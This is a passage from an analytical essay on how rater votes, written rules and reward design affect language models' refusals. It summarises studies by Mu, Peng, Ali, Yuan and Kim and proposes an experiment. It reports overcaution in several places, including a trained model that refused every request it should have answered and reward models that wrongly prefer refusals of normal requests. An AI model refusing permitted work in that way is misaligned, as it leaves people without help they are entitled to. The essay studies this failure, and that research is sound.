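| All votes or soft labels | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Majority labels from panels of five | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Separate rewards | 2.20 and −1.39 | 0.49 and 0.49 |
| Average of the separate rewards | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Only the separate rewards show that the pools differ. They also allow the camps' scores to be averaged. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider this average the best target for a single model that has to serve different types of user. If the model starts from even odds and β is 1, the average gap of 0.76 would make it refuse 68% of the time, compared with 62% for the pooled votes.

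To estimate separate rewards, a developer must know who cast each vote and have enough votes from each rater or group. With only a few votes per person, an undecided rater who happened to choose refusal three times in a row would look like someone who consistently prefers it. Many public datasets don't include this information.

Developers could also use the separate rewards to give each user a model suited to their own camp. That would be a good way to settle disagreements about length or tone, since the result mostly affects the user. But with borderline requests, the harm may fall on somebody else. An owner who chose the permissive model would get the list of ways to physically discipline a pet, and the dog would suffer from any mistake in judging the risk.

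## What models trained on these votes learn about refusing

Researchers have also measured refusals or harm in real models, some trained on human judgments and others on written rules instead. Some models were far too cautious and others too permissive. Split votes may be partly responsible, but the mix of requests, the instructions and the choice of responses to compare also affect how cautious a model becomes.

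### Models that refused too much

A model can become too cautious even when its raters agree. Anthropic's instructions to consider only harm could have produced the evasive answers of 2022 without any disagreement among raters.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case at OpenAI, a model trained partly on scores from raters who knew the company's policy and had labelled similar requests for months. For each request, a rater collected four responses from a model and scored them from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a refusal, a short, polite one got a 7 and a response with forbidden content got a 1. The trained model produced nothing unsafe in testing, but it also refused every request it should have answered.

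The researchers traced the failure to the data, which contained too few low-scoring refusals of requests that deserved an answer. Suppose raters compare a good answer with a sloppy one for every harmless question about dogs, and a refusal with a harmful answer for every dangerous question. Even if all their labels are correct and unanimous, refusals win every comparison in which they appear, so the reward model has no evidence that "I can't help with that" is a bad reply to a question about dog food.

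### Written rules instead of raters' scores

Mu and colleagues fixed the data and compared the resulting model with one trained on written rules. They broke the policy down into simple statements about a response, such as that it refuses or that it criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. These estimates then adjusted the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

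total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is usually the probability that a statement is true, and *w* is its weight. An algorithm set the weights so that, as far as possible, a response the policy ranked higher would score at least one point more than one it ranked lower.

In an invented example, the helpfulness scores for the pet question are 3 for the list of methods, 1 for a refusal that scolds the user and 0.5 for a polite refusal. If the policy is to refuse, the weights might be +5 for refusing and −1.5 for criticising the user. The totals would then be 3 for the list, 4.5 for the scolding refusal and 5.5 for the polite one. If OpenAI decided that the model should answer instead, it could make the list score highest by giving refusing a negative weight, without collecting new votes.

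The next table compares three large models: one trained only on helpfulness data, one also trained on the raters' safety scores, and one trained using the rules. Researchers who knew the policy well decided which requests should be answered and labelled the responses without knowing which model had produced them. The XSTest column, which Mu and colleagues graded automatically, covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the question about killing a Python process.

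| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Answered when it should | Answered on XSTest | Answered on flagged requests (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Raters' safety scores added | 100% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 60% |
| Written rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 91% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures. The researchers thought the model should answer 283 of the test requests, of which 198 came from XSTest and 85 were real user requests that an automated filter had flagged as unsafe. If each model answered XSTest requests at the same rate in both tests, the model trained on raters' scores must have refused about 40% of the flagged requests. These are the study's closest match to borderline requests, and most of the over-refusal seems to have involved them.

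The rules made the model less cautious, and it produced disallowed content more often than the model trained on raters' scores. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the content was. The experiment doesn't show that raters' disagreements caused the over-refusal, because the model trained on rules was also trained on specially generated responses that included bad refusals and bad answers, which the first set of human data lacked. Better coverage could explain much of the improvement.

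When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on raters' scores, over-refusals fell by 16% in a smaller language model. Keeping the rules but changing the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious by changing this ratio, without changing how any response is judged.

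### When users complain about a refusal

In OpenAI's experiment, raters' safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. An even smaller set of labels had a large effect in a study of user feedback. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on WildChat conversations, using the user's next message as a judgment of the previous response. A language model sorted these messages into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit praise. Removing unclear cases left about 186,000 examples.

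Users often complained when a model refused a sensitive request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for complaints about justified refusals, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. They also reclassified about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because they resembled nearby positive messages in the same conversation. The table shows the effect of leaving out either step for their smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model. The test pairs came from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

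| Training data | Preferred the refusal of a sensitive request | Preferred the helpful answer to a normal request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without correcting complaints | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without adding positive messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either step | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Correcting 572 labels switched the reward model from usually preferring harmful answers to usually preferring refusals. It also raised the share of normal requests for which the model wrongly preferred a refusal from 3% to 28%. Peng and colleagues say leaving out the correction is harmful, which is true for sensitive requests, but a developer worried about over-refusal could disagree.

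Each conversation had one user, so there were no split votes to merge. The effect came from replacing the user's judgment with another model's view of when a refusal is justified. Pasch's arena data give reason to expect a similar effect, since users rarely prefer a refusal of their own requests.

The third row is harder to explain, because the added positive messages weren't selected for anything to do with refusals, yet leaving them out lowered the preference for refusals by 22 points. Almost any change to the data may shift how a reward model judges refusals. If so, a single training run is weak evidence about the effect of one particular change. The table also shows only the reward model's preferences, and a language model trained on its scores might refuse more or less often than these figures suggest.

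### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied how they handled disagreement between raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or threatening language. Each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs had about three raters, who disagreed on the five-point scale in 85% of cases.

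The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used each to train seven language models with direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings or labels before pairing | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
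| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating, break ties at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 260 (estimate) | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, and that keeping the disagreement worked 53% better than majority voting. The poor result for unanimous ratings is weak evidence for their conclusion, because that training set was much smaller. Training set size doesn't explain the difference between averaging and majority voting, though, since both start with one label per item.

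The five-point scale may explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater. If three raters choose 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, so the procedure picks one of their ratings at random, whereas averaging gives 3. Three people rating completely at random would choose three different ratings 48% of the time. Real ratings are less scattered, but some items had only two raters, who tie whenever they disagree. The "majority" label was therefore often one person's opinion. Three raters choosing between a refusal and a full compliance always produce a majority unless one of them calls a tie, so averaging might not have the same advantage in that case.

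The experiment also didn't measure refusals. A model can improve its toxicity score by answering politely, refusing or changing the subject. The rated responses came from a model without safety filters, so raters probably saw few refusals. If a developer kept every vote on comply-versus-refuse pairs, votes from permissive raters could just as easily make the model refuse less.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084. Agreement within each group was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for both women and men, so a developer who trained a separate model for each group would still have a lot of disagreement to handle.

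### Rewarding partial help

OpenAI has since moved away from training models to choose between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with a technical question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the question in detail but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in blunter words. Its training had focused on what the user seemed to intend, so a small change in wording affected its decision more than what the answer would contain.

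The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, teaches a model to choose between a direct answer, safe general guidance and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward for a response is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the safety score measures how well the response follows a written policy. A response can also count as helpful if it gives useful alternatives or explains a refusal well. The next table applies the formula to the pet question with invented scores.

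| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of physical methods | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Advice about firmness and routine | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The partial answer wins here. The list would win if its safety score under the policy were above 0.67. The raters still disagree about physical discipline, but the people who write the policy now settle the disagreement by deciding how unsafe the list is.

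Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a reasoning model, one trained to refuse and the other trained to give safe completions. Both had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and graded the responses automatically. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe responses to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered cautions and alternatives where the other version just declined.

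Three to five human raters also compared the two versions on each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the new version's responses safe and 87% of the older version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one in 30%, with the rest tied. When asked which response better balanced helpfulness and avoiding harm, they preferred the new version much more often.

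That is good evidence that the method improved the model, and it fits users' liking for partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. It is little help in understanding split votes, because the researchers changed the reward and added a middle option without varying how they treated disagreement. The averages also don't show how often raters disagreed on the same prompt. Raters who split over a curt refusal and a full answer might agree on a partial answer, which would remove the disagreement before anyone had to merge their votes. But for some requests, the user wants only the specific detail, and a partial answer would not resolve the disagreement.

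*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research towards safe answers that include explanations and offer alternatives. Its method steers a model's responses as the model writes them, aiming to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. This might make refusals less annoying, but the developer would still have to decide which requests to refuse.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

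Over-refusal can also fall without any change in human judgments. Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They suspected that such models refuse ambiguous requests too readily because their reasoning rarely explores what a harmful answer would involve. On harmful prompts, they therefore rewarded the model for reasoning that an automated moderation tool rated as somewhat harmful, up to a cap, and separately for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

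Their model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A version trained on the same data with a reward only for the final answer scored 0.892. The combined measure is a quadratic mean:

score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

This average favors models with uneven scores. A model with perfect safety that answered 80% of the harmless requests would score 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both. A model that refused every request would still score 0.71. The combined score alone therefore can't show how much of SEAR's improvement came from fewer refusals. Mu and colleagues' F1 score, a harmonic mean, would give the model that refused every request a zero.

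Kim and Kumar used the same starting model, prompts and reward models for both versions, so the improvement probably came from how they assigned rewards to reasoning and answers. The training data already contained a decision about whether the model should refuse, because every prompt was in either the harmful or the harmless set, though no panel had voted on refusal. Refusing the pet question would earn a high reward if the question were in the harmful set, where the model is rewarded for a safe answer, but little if it were in the harmless set.

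### An experiment that varies only the split pairs

None of these comparisons varies only the treatment of split votes and measures refusals. Ali and colleagues come closest on the treatment of disagreement, and Peng and colleagues come closest on the effect of a few labels about refusing. An experiment could combine the two approaches.

The researchers would start with several thousand comply-versus-refuse pairs, each judged by at least five raters under the same guidelines. They would train copies of one base model on the same clear pairs and vary only how they treat the pairs that split the raters.

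| Version | Treatment of split pairs | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | One majority label for each pair | The usual practice |
| All votes | Each pair counts once, with its votes as a soft label | Whether hiding the minority changes refusals |
| Dropped | Remove the split pairs | Whether clear cases determine the model's behaviour on borderline requests |
| Smaller majority set | Keep the split pairs and remove the same number of clear ones | Whether a smaller dataset explains the result for the dropped version |
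| Written rule | Label the split pairs according to one explicit policy | Whether replacing the votes changes refusals |

Each pair should have the same total weight with soft labels as with a majority label, because a version trained on five times as many labels might learn more just from the extra labels. The clear pairs should include some where a refusal loses to a good answer. Otherwise, all five versions could repeat the failure of OpenAI's first model.

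Before training, a new panel would vote on a separate set of borderline requests. The researchers would then measure how often each version of the model fully complies with those requests, hedges, partly complies or refuses. They should also test clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, since a version might refuse all kinds of requests more often without having learned anything about the contested ones.

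If β is too small, training could push both the majority and all-votes versions to refuse almost every time, hiding a real difference in the reward model's scores. With a β of 1, the earlier calculation gave refusal rates of 62% and 72%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 340 independent test requests per version. That is manageable, but each version also needs several training runs, because Peng and colleagues' results shifted considerably after a change that wasn't aimed at refusals.

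If the majority version refused more than the all-votes version, the way developers count votes would be the cause. If only the written rule made a difference, the counting method would matter less than who decides. Training a second set of all five versions on data with twice as many plainly harmful requests would show whether either effect is large compared with the effect of changing the mix of requests.

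### One rule or several views

Developers have to choose a remedy before anyone runs this experiment. One option is to write a single rule about borderline requests and train raters or automated graders to apply it. Mu and colleagues argue that raters without precise instructions fall back on personal biases. In one of their experiments, some raters preferred responses that gave users at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A written rule could fix that, but more votes from the same raters might not have. A rule is also easier to change, and if the developer publishes it, critics can object to a specific sentence.

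The usual objection is that a few people at a company then settle a question on which the public disagrees. Ali and colleagues warn that this can exclude the views of underrepresented groups. OpenAI's papers do little to answer the objection. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated about the policy, and treat its design as outside the scope of their work. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour because newer models could handle more nuance. The old policy had the model refuse anything too close to advice on wrongdoing. The new one allows, for instance, a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not detailed instructions. That may well be a better rule, but it rests on the company's own judgment about risk and usefulness.

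Defenders of a single rule can reply that raters' votes don't remove central control. The developer still chooses the raters, the requests, the guidelines and the method of counting, and may do this less openly than if it wrote a policy. Defenders can also point out that Yuan and colleagues' raters preferred the new model without seeing the policy. This shows that a central rule can produce results that most people like, but not that the minority would accept them.

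The other option is to represent several views. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training against a single reward model makes a model's outputs more uniform and narrows the range of views they reflect. Ali and colleagues mention three alternatives: letting users steer a model towards a perspective, matching the distribution of views in a population, and presenting several reasonable responses. All three make sense for a question about politics or taste.

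Methods for representing rater disagreement work less well for refusals. If a model refused as often as raters in the population would, a determined user could keep asking until it answered. If it presented several responses together, a refusal combined with the requested information would satisfy the permissive rater but give the cautious rater nothing she wanted. And if users could choose their own level of caution, the least cautious setting available would determine how well third parties were protected.

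Supporters of including several views can answer that a developer could set a minimum standard for serious harm to others and let users choose only above it, for example between a blunt answer and one with warnings. Ali and colleagues go further and argue that including more views improves safety. Their results support this for toxic language, where keeping all the ratings made the models more polite, but they don't show that it would stop a model from giving dangerous instructions.

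A minimum standard seems the most reasonable compromise because it limits the central decision to cases where someone other than the user could get hurt. But it won't settle the pet question. Raters who think a tug on the leash is ordinary training would leave it to the user, while those who think it is cruelty would apply the minimum standard, so the developer would still have to decide between them.
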